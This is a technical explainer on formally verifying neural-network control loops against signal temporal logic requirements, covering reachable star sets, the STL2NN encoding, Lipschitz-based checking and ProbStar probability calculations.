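In each row, the smallest possible value of CEβ is minus the sum of the absolute values of that row's entries in CE. Proposition 2 of the paper moves this sum to the right-hand side:

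CGα ≤ d − Cc + Σⱼ |CEⱼ|,

where Eⱼ is the j-th column of E and the absolute value applies to each entry. The error variables have disappeared. Any α outside this polyhedron certainly avoids the violating states, while an α inside it may or may not reach them. Since every row uses its own worst β, the polyhedron can be somewhat larger than necessary.

Suppose the analysis of the one-neuron loop gave x(1) = −α + 0.1β instead of −α. The condition x ≥ −0.2 fails at step 0 only if α < −0.2, and it can fail at step 1 only if −α < −0.2 + 0.1, which means α > 0.1. These ranges don't overlap, so the analysis proves ◇[0,1] (x ≥ −0.2) despite the 0.1β error.

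Algorithm 2 translates the STL formula into the clauses of RTL, but replaces the yes/no test on each set with a computation on α. For each clause, it starts with the full range of α. For each alternative in the clause, it intersects the remaining values of α with those that might violate that alternative, then deletes any empty polyhedra. The values that remain after the last alternative might violate the whole clause. The algorithm collects these values from all clauses in a list, and if the list is empty, every trajectory satisfies the formula.

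With exact sets, ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) has one clause with two alternatives. The first removes every α except those below zero, and the second removes the rest. To save time, the implementation replaces beforehand any inequality that is true or false throughout a reachable set with a constant.

Algorithm 3 begins with a single time step that spans the whole horizon, which takes little computation but gives coarse sets. If Algorithm 2 returns an empty list, the system is safe. Otherwise, Algorithm 3 runs the same check on the negated formula. This produces a list of polyhedra containing every α that might satisfy the original formula, so an α outside all of them certainly violates it. If there is no such α, the algorithm halves the time step and starts again.

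An α outside all the polyhedra must violate at least one inequality of each. A binary variable for each inequality marks whether it fails, so the search is a mixed-integer linear program. The program minimises the sum of the absolute values of α's entries, which gives a start and input sequence near the centre of their ranges. For □[0,1] (x ≥ −0.5) in the one-neuron loop, the satisfying starts are those with −0.5 ≤ α ≤ 0.5. The program would return a start just outside, such as 0.51, whose next state is −0.51. An engineer can simulate this trajectory to see what went wrong.

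Kochdumper and Bak prove that the algorithm terminates with the right answer for every decidable instance. Errors come from enclosing the reachable set, converting the formula to discrete times, and treating inputs as constant within each step. They show that all three errors shrink to zero as the time step does. The undecidable instances are systems that lie exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula, and Kochdumper and Bak expect these to be rare in practice.

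The requirement ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) is such a boundary case. If the state at step 1 has any error e > 0, so that x(1) = −α + eβ, initial states between −e and 0 remain undecided. A smaller time step narrows this range but never eliminates it. Exact star sets in discrete time have no such error, so they decide the requirement without refinement.

In the mobile-robot test, a robot must visit one region within four seconds, be in a second region exactly six seconds later, and always avoid a third. Its reachable set is never entirely inside the first region, so the whole-set check fails no matter how accurate the sets are. By using the shared variables, the new verifier proved the requirement in 2.89 seconds.

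Kochdumper and Bak also took six linear benchmarks from the 2022 ARCH competition and wrote two requirements for each, one that holds and one that narrowly fails. The whole-set check rejected all twelve requirements. Their verifier classified each one correctly, in the following times.

| Benchmark | States | Time-varying input | Requirement that holds | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
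| BLDC01 | 49 | no | 57.7 s | 25.2 s |
| BLDF01 | 48 | yes | 59.8 s | 32.5 s |
| CBC01 | 201 | no | 5.2 s | 9.1 s |
| CBF01 | 200 | yes | 17.9 s | 30.8 s |
| HEAT01 | 125 | no | 9.1 s | 20.1 s |
| HEAT02 | 1,000 | no | 52.8 s | 50.8 s |

The number of states does not reliably predict verification time, since a system with 49 states took longer than one with 1,000. The largest benchmark has the same structure as the one-neuron example. Its temperature x₁₅₁ must either stay above 0.07 from time 3 to time 4 or fall below 0.07 at some point from time 4 to time 6. Neither condition holds for all initial states, but each initial state satisfies at least one. If the second time window ends at 5 instead of 6, some initial state satisfies neither, and the verifier returns its trajectory.

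### From zonotopes to star sets and ReLU splits

Most of this method carries over to a neural network loop with a linear plant in discrete time. The bounds −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 become the star's general constraints Cα ≤ d. A disturbance adds new variables at every step, as the inputs do in Kochdumper and Bak's algorithm. Exact star analysis has no error variables, so the sum in Proposition 2 is zero and the list from Algorithm 2 contains exactly the α that violate the formula. So any point in a non-empty polyhedron on the list is a counterexample, apart from the boundary points discussed above, and a linear program can find one without binary variables.

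ReLU splits make the reachable sets branch into a tree, where each path from the root to a leaf is one trace. The constraints at a leaf include all those added along its path, so they identify the initial states and disturbances whose trajectories follow that path for the whole horizon. The verifier uses these constraints to evaluate the formula on each path, and the loop satisfies the formula if every path does.

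When the starts in the one-neuron loop range from −1.5 to 1, the split at α = −1 gives two paths. On the path with α ≥ −1, ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) holds by the same argument as before. On the other path, x(1) = α + 2 is at least 0.5, so the formula holds there too. The verifier must record which star at step 0 produced each star at step 1. If it stored only an unordered collection of stars for each step, it could combine a start from one path with a successor from the other, which would reintroduce spurious traces.

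Over-approximated neurons lose part of this. For the same starts, the neuron's input α + 1 ranges from −0.5 to 2. The triangular bound on its output y is then

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ α + 1,  y ≤ 0.8(α + 1.5),

and the next state is x(1) = α + 2 − 2y. At α = −0.5, the true output is y = 0.5 and the next state is 0.5. But the triangle allows any y up to 0.8, which would give x(1) = −0.1. Both states would then be negative, in violation of ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0). The same happens for every α between −2/3 and 0, so the analysis can't prove a requirement that exact analysis proves easily.

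The variable α still determines the start, but the trajectory now depends on y as well, so the verifier has to search for violations over α and y together. As in a reach-avoid check, finding none proves the requirement, but a violating pair may be impossible for the actual network. A simulation from that pair's start can show whether that start violates the formula, but not whether another start does.

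Proposition 2 does not apply directly to y, because it assumes that each error variable ranges over [−1, 1] regardless of α. In the triangle, the range of y depends on α. Leaving y in the linear program is more accurate than replacing it with its worst value over the entire star, which is sound but discards the relation between y and α.

Kochdumper and Bak's termination guarantee doesn't apply to over-approximated neurons either. The errors in their method vanish as the time step shrinks, but the controller's sampling period is part of the loop, so the verifier can't shrink it without changing the system. Computing intermediate states of the plant more finely doesn't change the triangle. To reduce the triangle's error, the verifier has to split the neuron or divide the initial set. Here, dividing the initial set at −1 removes the error completely, because the neuron is then active throughout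 one part and inactive throughout the other.

The faster scheme that Tran and colleagues used for the braking system loses even more information, because its boxes break the link through α at every step. A formula can then be checked only on whole sets, with all the spurious traces that this check allows.

### What happens between samples

A proof on a discrete-time trace covers only the states at the sampling times. Suppose the one-neuron loop describes a vehicle moving along a line, with its speed u held constant for one second. Its position then changes steadily from α to −α. If α lies between 0.6 and 1, the position is at least 0.6 at time 0 and at most −0.6 at time 1. The vehicle is outside an obstacle between −0.5 and 0.5 at both sampling times, but every trajectory passes through the obstacle in between.

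Roehm et al. and Kochdumper and Bak address this with two kinds of reachable set, one containing the states at a single time point and the other containing all states that occur between two neighbouring time points. An "always" requirement has to hold on both kinds. If an interval in the formula doesn't match the time step, the translation adjusts it in the direction that makes the formula harder to satisfy. With steps of 0.5 seconds, it lengthens □[0,0.8] to □[0,1], whereas it has to shorten an "eventually" window. The requirement "x₁ > 2 at 0.5 seconds, or x₂ > 3 throughout the first 0.8 seconds" becomes five clauses, one for each of the time points 0, 0.5 and 1 and one for each of the two intervals between them.

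The sets between time points are less precise, which can weaken or remove their dependence on α. Kochdumper and Bak's formula encloses the movement between two time points by averaging the two basis vectors and adding half their difference times an error variable β. Over the full second, the position moves from α to −α. The basis vectors 1 and −1 average to zero, so the enclosure is x = β, which contains every state but no longer depends on the starting position. Over the first tenth of a second, the position moves from α to 0.8α, and the enclosure is x = 0.9α + 0.1β. Smaller steps restore the dependence on α and shrink the error. The same construction would work for a network loop with a linear plant, because the control is constant between samples and depends linearly on α along each path.

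Whether checking only the samples is enough depends on the formula. If a trajectory satisfies an inequality at some sample, it also satisfies "eventually" in continuous time. But an inequality can hold at every sample and fail between them, so checking the samples can't prove "always". Nested operators can cause a subtler error. Suppose a formula requires a good state within three steps of every moment, and the only good samples are 0 and 4. The windows that begin at samples 0 and 1 each contain one, but the window that begins halfway between them ends at 3.5 and may contain no good state. Requiring a good state within two steps when checking the samples prevents this particular error.

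### Hybrid zonotopes and SMT solvers

Splitting and unions both multiply the number of sets. A hybrid zonotope can store many of them in one object. It has continuous variables between −1 and 1, binary variables equal to −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect them. With n binary variables, it can represent a union of up to 2ⁿ convex sets, including sets with gaps between them. Testing whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is still hard because it is a mixed-integer problem, but the solver can select which combinations of binary values to examine.

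*Formal Verification of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications Using Hybrid Zonotope-Based Reachability Analysis* (Hadjiloizou, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies hybrid zonotopes to linear temporal logic, which has the same operators as STL but no time bounds. The method works backwards from the states that satisfy the innermost parts of the formula. For a parking task with five free spaces, it computes the states from which a car can reach each space, and then takes the union. It finds the states from which some choice of controls satisfies the formula, whereas a verifier for a neural network loop has to check the controls that the network outputs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to neural network loops whose controllers have internal memory.

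Another approach encodes the system and the negated formula as a single logical problem instead of computing reachable sets. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logical formulas containing arithmetic, then searches for a solution, and any solution describes a counterexample. *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, from the South Korean university POSTECH, presents STLmc, a tool that first separates the formula into parts that depend on different stretches of time. STLmc can also require a minimum robustness value ε, so that small disturbances don't change the result.

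STLmc's guarantee applies up to a time limit and a limit on the number of discrete changes. In POSTECH's experiments, the limit on discrete changes was 20 for systems with linear dynamics but only 5 for those described by general differential equations. STLmc handles jumps and nonlinear dynamics that Kochdumper and Bak's verifier does not, but this generality makes it slower. On a small linear example whose input they held constant, Kochdumper and Bak measured 1,462 seconds for STLmc and 0.25 seconds for their own tool. That comparison isn't much evidence about nonlinear systems, which their tool can't verify. Another option is to translate the formula itself into a ReLU network, which keeps the problem within neural network verification.

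### The status of Star Temporal Logic

The star-set tools do not yet offer a finished yes/no logic of this kind. In their 2025 paper on StarV, Tran and colleagues list Star Temporal Logic (StarTL), intended for star sets without probabilities, as under development. No paper describing it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. For the September 2026 release of NNV, Tumlin and colleagues list verification features including safety, robustness and fairness, but no temporal logic.

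ProbStarTL already has much of what this check needs. A yes/no version could use the same sets of α and test whether the part that violates the formula is empty. Checking that the probability is 1 would not be equivalent. In the one-neuron loop, the formula ◇[0,1] (x > 0) fails for only one start, α = 0. That point has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution, so the formula holds with probability 1 even though one trajectory violates it.

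## Turning the formula into a ReLU network

The robustness value of a bounded STL formula is a nested combination of minimums and maximums of linear margins. ReLU neurons can compute both operations exactly, so a ReLU network can compute the robustness value. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this to turn STL verification into an ordinary reachability problem for one large network. Tran and colleagues credit this paper with the first method for verifying STL requirements of learning-enabled control loops.

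### Minimum and maximum from ReLUs

The construction rests on two identities:

min(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

max(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)]

The first two terms combine to x + y, and the last two ReLUs add to |x − y|. For x = 3 and y = −5, the four ReLUs output 0, 2, 8 and 0. The minimum is ½(0 − 2 − 8 − 0) = −5 and the maximum is ½(0 − 2 + 8 + 0) = 3.

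Anyone implementing this should check the formulas before copying them. The 2023 paper's formula for the maximum swaps two weight matrices. Slides by a co-author, *Testing “it” in an open world assumption* (Fainekos, 2023), have a plus sign instead of a minus sign in front of ReLU(−x − y), which would make the minimum of 3 and −5 equal to −3.

### Building the formula's network

Hashemi and colleagues call the translation STL2NN. It involves no training, because the formula determines every weight. They first move each "not" inwards until it applies directly to an inequality. The network's input is the whole trajectory x(0), …, x(K), where K is the horizon of the formula. Its first layer computes the margin of every inequality at every step, which gives at most m(K + 1) numbers for m different inequalities. The remaining layers compute the minimums and maximums in the definition of robustness.

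The algorithm evaluates an operator over a long window by comparing values in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For example, □[0,100] involves 101 values, which takes seven rounds. The depth of STL2NN grows with the logarithm of the horizon and linearly with the size of the formula. If a later layer needs a value from an earlier one, extra neurons copy it forward.

Checking the earlier rule about restoring a short gap takes 20 rounds for a 20-second run at ten steps per second: six for the innermost "always", five for the "eventually", one for the implication and eight for the outer "always". If the network computes each intermediate result once, it needs 17,981 pairwise comparisons, or about 72,000 ReLUs. A written-out list of violations would contain far more combinations, 51³¹ for each starting step. But exact star analysis splits a set wherever two margins change order, so it can still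 produce separate stars for some of those combinations.

### Attaching the control loop

A second network computes the trajectory from the initial state. It has one block per time step, and each block copies all earlier states forward and appends the next one, which the controller and the plant compute. Hashemi and colleagues call this the trapezium network because each block is wider than the one before. Its last block feeds STL2NN, so the combined network maps an initial state to a single robustness value.

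For this network to contain only ReLUs and linear maps, the controller must be a ReLU network, and the plant must be either linear or a ReLU network. Plants modeled as ReLU networks are common in reinforcement learning, where engineers often train a network to predict the next state because they have no equations. Any proof then applies to the trained model, not the physical system, and only to the sampled states.

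Only the formula's part of the network has logarithmic depth. The trajectory part's depth grows in proportion to the horizon, so a controller with three hidden layers contributes 840 layers over the gap rule's 280 steps, compared with 20 rounds for the formula.

The one-neuron loop is small enough to do by hand. Its requirement here is □[0,1] (x ≤ 1.5), and the combined network computes:

1. h = ReLU(α + 1), with a copy of α
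2. x(1) = α + 2 − 2h
3. the margins a = 1.5 − α and b = 1.5 − x(1)
4. ρ = min(a, b), using the four ReLUs above

For α between −1 and 1, x(1) is again −α, so b = 1.5 + α. The sum a + b is 3 for every α in this range, so the first ReLU of the minimum outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. The difference a − b is −2α, which changes sign at α = 0, so the exact method splits the star there. The output is ½(3 − 2α) = 1.5 − α on the half with α ≥ 0 and 1.5 + α on the other half. Both halves give the range [0.5, 1.5], so every trajectory stays at least 0.5 below the limit at both steps.

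Over-approximation finds the same range without splitting. The triangular bounds limit the last two ReLUs to 1 − α and 1 + α. These add up to 2, so the output is at least ½(3 − 2) = 0.5.

### Reading the output range

| Range of the robustness value | Exact analysis | Over-approximate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end above 0 | Every trajectory satisfies the formula | Every trajectory satisfies the formula |
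| 0 strictly inside | Some trajectories satisfy it and others violate it | Undecided |
| Upper end below 0 | Every trajectory violates the formula | Every trajectory violates the formula |

Exact analysis can decide the middle case because actual trajectories reach both ends of the range. It also identifies the starting states that violate the formula. For □[0,1] (x ≤ 0.5), the range is [−0.5, 0.5], and intersecting the two output stars with ρ < 0 leaves the starting states with α > 0.5 and those with α < −0.5.

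A range whose lower end is exactly zero needs more care. The formula ◇[0,1] (x ≥ 0) has robustness |α|, so its range is [0, 1]. Hashemi and colleagues define verification as showing that robustness is strictly positive for every start. This loop fails that test at α = 0, even though every trajectory satisfies the formula. If a formula without "not" contains only inequalities of the form ≥ or ≤, a robustness value of zero also implies satisfaction, because a minimum is at least zero exactly when all its parts are, and a maximum is at least zero exactly when at least one part is. A lower end of zero is therefore enough to prove such a formula, but not one with strict inequalities.

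### How the encoding affects precision

Under over-approximation, the result can depend on how the network encodes a maximum. Suppose the starting states range from −1.5 to 1 and the requirement is ◇[0,1] (x ≥ −0.3). The exact robustness range is [0.3, 1.3], so the loop satisfies the requirement by a margin of at least 0.3. As before, the triangular bound on the controller's neuron adds unreachable states at step 1.

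With the four-ReLU maximum, over-approximation gives [−0.05, 1.3], which proves nothing. The first two ReLUs exist only to carry the sum x + y through the layer, and their errors should cancel. But the triangular bound treats each of them separately, so they don't. A shorter identity avoids this problem:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x),  min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

The shorter identity needs one ReLU and a copy of x, and STL2NN already has neurons that copy values. It gives a range of [0.05, 1.3], which proves the requirement. The rest of the gap to 0.3 comes from the controller's own neuron. The shorter identity also avoids needless splits in exact analysis. The four-ReLU version splits a star wherever x + y changes sign, even though that sign doesn't affect which of x and y is smaller or larger.

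In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) found the bounds from ReLU reachability too loose for their purpose, so they replaced the ReLUs in both the plant model and STL2NN with Bernstein polynomials. The coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial directly bound its values.

The reduction does have the advantage of working with any reachability tool for neural networks. Fainekos lists CROWN, POLAR, Sherlock, Veritex and NNV, and names NNV's exact and over-approximate star methods. General verifiers have continued to develop since. For example, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial on using that verifier for control problems, because many earlier methods depended on a particular system structure or scaled poorly to high-dimensional systems.

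Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance. However, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* notes that a standard hardness argument needs one network input for every logical variable. The combined network here has as many inputs as the plant has states, however long the formula is. Its size can still make the analysis slow. Tran and colleagues built ProbStarTL to work directly on the reachable sets, which avoids analysing such a large network. The cruise-control case later compares the running times.

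### The Lipschitz method

Controllers often use smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, for which star sets can't give exact results. Hashemi and colleagues' second method, Lip-Verify, handles these functions and, in principle, nonlinear plants. It simulates the loop from systematically chosen starting states and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the results to the states in between.

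A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Here the function maps each initial state to its robustness value. If every allowed initial state lies within distance δ of a simulated one, and the robustness at every simulated initial state is greater than Lδ, then the robustness is positive at every allowed initial state.

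The formula contributes little to L. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) proves that if two trajectories never differ by more than Δ, their robustness values differ by at most Δ, provided that the margin of each inequality is a distance in state space. This is because a minimum or maximum changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. L therefore mostly measures how far the loop can drive neighbouring trajectories apart.

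For □[0,1] (x ≤ 1.5) in the one-neuron loop, the robustness is 1.5 − |α|, so L = 1. A single simulation from α = 0 has robustness 1.5, and every other start is within distance 1 of it. The robustness is therefore at least 0.5 everywhere, the same bound the star sets gave.

The method is sound if the value used for L is at least the true constant. Hashemi and colleagues also call it complete, which holds if the allowed starts form a full-dimensional region, such as a box, and the worst robustness over all starts is not zero. A fine enough grid then proves the requirement if the worst robustness is positive, or contains a violating start if it is negative. If it is exactly zero, no grid settles the question. Kochdumper and Bak's verifier has the same kind of boundary case.

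The number of simulations a proof needs depends on how tightly one can bound L. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an easy upper bound is the product of the sizes of the weights along the network. In the one-neuron loop, the plant carries over a difference in x unchanged and the control can add twice that difference, so the easy bound is 3 per step. The true value is 1 because the two effects partly cancel. With L = 3, proving the two-step requirement takes five evenly spaced simulations instead of one. Over ten steps the bound grows to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and proving □[0,10] (x ≤ 1.5) takes 118,097 simulations, although the true constant is still 1.

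Adding states multiplies the number of simulations, because a grid needs the same resolution along every axis. With 118,097 points per axis, a plant with two states would require about 14 billion simulations. Tighter bounds on L therefore justify a good deal of computation. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), for example, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues bound the constant around a given input by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. They also include a test for whether the bound is exact.

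In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues tested star reachability on ReLU loops and Lip-Verify on loops with other activation functions. The plants were either linear or neural networks. The argument for Lip-Verify extends to other nonlinear plants, but the experiments did not test it on them.

### When a robustness range is useful

A range is more useful in practice than a yes/no answer mainly because it gives a tolerance for errors in the model. In the one-neuron loop, the lower end of 0.5 means the requirement x ≤ 1.5 also holds for a real system whose states always stay within 0.4 of the model's. This matters most when the plant is a trained network, which is never an exact copy of the system. Applying the tolerance to the real system requires a reliable bound on the model's error, which has to be established separately.

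Robustness ranges can also guide a search for failures. Tsujio and colleagues analyse control programs with several branches, where k branches over H steps produce up to kᴴ sequences of decisions. They group these sequences and bound the robustness of each group. They discard the groups that the lower bound shows to be safe, rank the rest by how likely they seem to contain a violation, and pass them to a simulation-based search. In tests on a water tank and a car engine controller, this sped up the search by up to 98%. A yes/no verifier would have returned "undecided" for many of these groups, without indicating which to try first.

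If the goal is only to determine whether the loop meets its requirement, a check on the shared predicate variables is enough, and the extra network is unnecessary. A yes/no answer also avoids the scaling problem of formulas that mix distance and speed.

A range is least informative when some initial states satisfy the formula and others violate it. The range [−0.5, 0.5] for □[0,1] (x ≤ 0.5) gives the best and worst cases but not how likely a violation is. If all initial states between −1 and 1 are equally likely, half the trajectories violate the formula. If nearly all initial states lie close to zero, almost none do, though the range is the same.

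## Putting probabilities on initial states and disturbances

If we know how the starting states are distributed, we can compute how likely a violation is. A ProbStar is a star set whose predicate variables α follow a Gaussian distribution, cut off by the star's own inequalities. Tran writes it as ⟨c, V, P, N(μ, Σ)⟩, where P stands for Cα ≤ d, μ is the mean of α and Σ is its covariance matrix. Its probability is

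Pr(Cα ≤ d), with α drawn from N(μ, Σ).

In the one-neuron loop, □[0,1] (x ≤ 0.5) fails for starts above 0.5 or below −0.5. If α has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the failing starts in [−1, 1] have total probability 0.272. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the total is about 0.0000006.

### Encoding a Gaussian start

The braking car from earlier starts 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. Suppose both quantities are Gaussian and independent, with the mean in the middle of the range and the ends three standard deviations away. With standard normal variables α₁ and α₂, the starting state is

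distance = 97.25 + 0.083α₁,  speed = 25.35 + 0.05α₂,  −3 ≤ α₁ ≤ 3,  −3 ≤ α₂ ≤ 3.

The means form the centre c, the standard deviations form the diagonal of V, and the limits are the inequalities Cα ≤ d. If distance and speed are correlated, with covariance matrix S, we factor S = LLᵀ and use L as the basis. The limits on distance and speed then become inequalities on combinations of α₁ and α₂.

A Gaussian variable can take any real value, so finite bounds always exclude some of its probability. The input-set mass is the probability that the untruncated Gaussian falls within the bounds. Bounding one variable to within three standard deviations of its mean keeps 0.9973 of its probability, and doing the same for five independent variables keeps 0.9973⁵ ≈ 0.9866.

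How we treat the remaining probability depends on what the limits mean. If the car physically cannot start outside them, the distribution is cut off there, and we should divide every computed probability by the input-set mass. Otherwise, starts outside the limits are possible but unexamined, and a cautious engineer counts them all as violations.

The published tests on the ACAS Xu networks also use the three-standard-deviation rule. Goubault and Putot (2024) describe the set-up in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*. Each input's mean is the midpoint of its range, and its standard deviation is a sixth of the range's width. The distribution therefore comes from the verification problem, not from data about real aircraft encounters. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing methods, but they don't estimate how often an aircraft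 would receive bad advice.

### Why exact analysis keeps the distribution

An affine map leaves α and its inequalities unchanged, so the image has the same Gaussian and the same probability.

A ReLU split divides a region of α into two pieces by adding one inequality to each. The pieces overlap only on a boundary of probability zero, so their masses add up to the mass of the original region. In the one-neuron loop with initial states between −1.5 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the input set has mass 0.9759. The split at α = −1 divides this into 0.9545, where the neuron is active, and 0.0214, where it is inactive.

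After a ReLU layer, the state may no longer have an ordinary probability density. In the square from the first section, with independent Gaussian coordinates centred on zero, the two ReLUs send every point with two negative coordinates to the origin, which then carries a quarter of the probability. Methods that carry the output distribution from layer to layer have to handle such concentrations. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) merges all the parts of a distribution that may collapse to zero, which loses some precision. A ProbStar avoids the problem by integrating over α, where the Gaussian is unchanged.

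To find the probability that the state is in an unsafe region at one time step, the verifier intersects each output star with the region and computes the probability mass of the α values that remain. It can add the masses of the pieces, even if their images overlap in the state space, because no α value belongs to more than one piece. Events at different times can share α values, so combining their probabilities takes more care, as the next section explains.

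The argument works for any activation function made of straight segments. Tran and colleagues list LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope, and Satlin and Satlins, which clip their input at both ends.

### Variables without a distribution

In the real network, a neuron's output y is a function of α, so the distribution of α determines that of y. Over-approximate analysis loses the distribution of y because the triangular bound keeps only a range of possible y values for each α.

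Inventing a probability distribution for y gives wrong answers. In the loop with starts from −1.5 to 1, a start at 0.3 always leads to x(1) = −0.3. The triangle relaxation allows any y from 1.3 to 1.44, which puts x(1) between −0.58 and −0.3. If we treated y as uniform over its range, we would conclude that this start reaches x(1) ≤ −0.5 with probability 0.29, when the true probability is 0.

We can still bound the violation probability. For an upper bound, we take the probability of all α for which at least one permitted y leads to a violation, and for a lower bound, the probability of all α for which every permitted y does. If x(1) ≤ −0.5 is unsafe, some y gives a violation whenever α ≥ 1/6, and every y does whenever α ≥ 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the violation probability is therefore between 0.136 and 0.347. The true value is 0.136, which equals the lower bound because the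 bottom edges of the triangle coincide with the ReLU. This need not happen in other examples.

Other verifiers use bounds of this kind from the start. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem on the inputs to individual neurons and uses linear bounds on the resulting subproblems. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to show that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability mass of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of safety, and one minus the mass of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. It chooses the boxes by sampling the network near the safety boundary and building a regression tree from the samples, so that large boxes cover the regions where nothing changes. The samples only guide the division,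 and the limits are valid because of the linear bounds, which also cover smooth activation functions that ProbStars can't handle.

StarV's approximate mode for probabilities doesn't use the triangle. It runs the exact splitting method and drops unlikely pieces along the way.

### Noise at every step

Gusts, sensor errors and imperfect actuators act throughout a run, not only at its start. Suppose the plant receives a fresh Gaussian disturbance w(k) at each step, independent of everything before it:

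x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E w(k).

We write w(k) = Lβ(k), where β(k) contains standard normal variables truncated at ±r. If the state and control at step k are c + Vα and c̃ + Ṽα, the next state has centre Ac + Bc̃ and basis [AV + BṼ, EL]. Its variables are α followed by β(k), and their covariance matrix gains an identity block for β(k). Sensor noise would enter the same way, except that its columns go into the network's input.

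If w(k) = 0.1β(k) in the one-neuron loop, then as long as the neuron stays active

x(1) = −α + 0.1β(0),  x(2) = α − 0.1β(0) + 0.1β(1).

The variable β(0) appears in both states, with opposite signs. A formula that compares the two steps depends on this shared variable, so the verifier can't discard old noise variables, and their number grows with the horizon. Over the 280 steps of the rule about restoring a short gap, a single noise source adds 280 variables to those that describe the initial state.

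The probabilities kept by the cut-offs also multiply. If we cut each of the 280 noise variables at three standard deviations, the input-set mass falls to 0.9973²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.47, so more than half of all runs contain at least one disturbance outside the analysed set. Cutting at 4.2 standard deviations keeps 99.3% of the mass, but it widens the sets and can cause more ReLU splits. Noise causes splits even in the small example, where noise-free runs starting in [−1, 1] never cross the kink at −1. When noise is added, a start at α = 1 leads to x(1) = −1 + 0.1β(0), which is on the inactive side half of the time.

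Star sets can therefore represent per-step Gaussian noise without any new theory, but the published ProbStar results assign probabilities only to the initial state. Although Tran and colleagues cite sensing and actuating errors as a reason to use probabilities, the plants their tool supports are linear systems in continuous or discrete time, with no random disturbance, and their probabilities refer to a truncated Gaussian input. Tran's cruise-control probabilities are also conditional on the initial set X₀. MaRDI's *List of research outcomes* records two longer papers, "Quantitative verification of learning-enabled systems using ProbStar reachability" and "ProbStar temporal logic for verifying complex behaviors of learning-enabled systems". These may cover per-step noise, so they are worth checking before concluding that the method lacks it.

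### Large linear systems

The number of random variables limits the method more than the number of states does. StarV can compute probabilities for linear systems that have thousands of states and no neural network, such as a finely divided model of heat flow. Tran and colleagues report nine such systems with up to 10,000 states.

For a system ẋ = Ax with initial basis V, the basis at time t is e^(At)V. With 10,000 states, the matrix e^(At) has 100 million entries. But if only ten quantities are random at the start, V has ten columns, and the verifier needs only the product of e^(At) with each column. It also needs only the few combinations of states that appear in the requirement.

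A Krylov method computes e^(At)v for one column v without forming the large matrix:

1. It multiplies v repeatedly by A to obtain v, Av, A²v and so on, up to a small number m of vectors.
2. It turns these into m perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q.
3. It forms the small m × m matrix H = QᵀAQ, which describes how A acts within the space those vectors span.
4. It approximates e^(At)v by ‖v‖ Q e^(Ht) e₁, where e₁ is the first unit vector.

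The Arnoldi iteration carries out steps 2 and 3 for a general matrix, and the Lanczos iteration does so with less computation when A is symmetric. Liu (2024) developed this combination of ProbStars and Krylov methods for discrete-time linear systems over a bounded time, and describes the results as approximations of the reachable set. They usually improve quickly as m grows, but a proof would also need a bound on the error.

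The projected basis turns an inequality on the 10,000 states into an inequality on ten α variables, so the probability calculation has ten dimensions. This reduction is lost if every state starts with its own independent uncertainty.

### Computing the mass of a polytope

The mass is easy to compute for a box with independent variables. Li and colleagues multiply one factor per variable,

Pr(aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ) = ½ [erf((bᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ)) − erf((aᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ))],

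where erf is the error function, which software evaluates almost to machine precision. ReLU splits cut the input set at oblique angles, so a ProbStar's inequalities usually describe a polytope that isn't a box. Its mass generally has no closed formula.

Alan Genz introduced a standard way to estimate such masses, which handles one variable at a time and reduces the problem to averaging products of one-dimensional probabilities. For example, suppose α₁ and α₂ have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and we want the mass of the triangle α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5, α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ 1. Any point in it must have α₁ between 0.5 and 1, which has probability 0.136. Suppose we draw α₁ = 0.75 from that range. Then α₂ must lie between 0.75 and 1, which has probability 0.044, so this draw contributes 0.136 × 0.044 = 0.0060. The average over many draws converges to the mass of the triangle, which is 0.0050. Plain sampling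 would hit the triangle only once in 200 attempts, but nearly every draw contributes to this estimate. Genz's method also replaces random draws with more evenly spread points, which reduces the error further.

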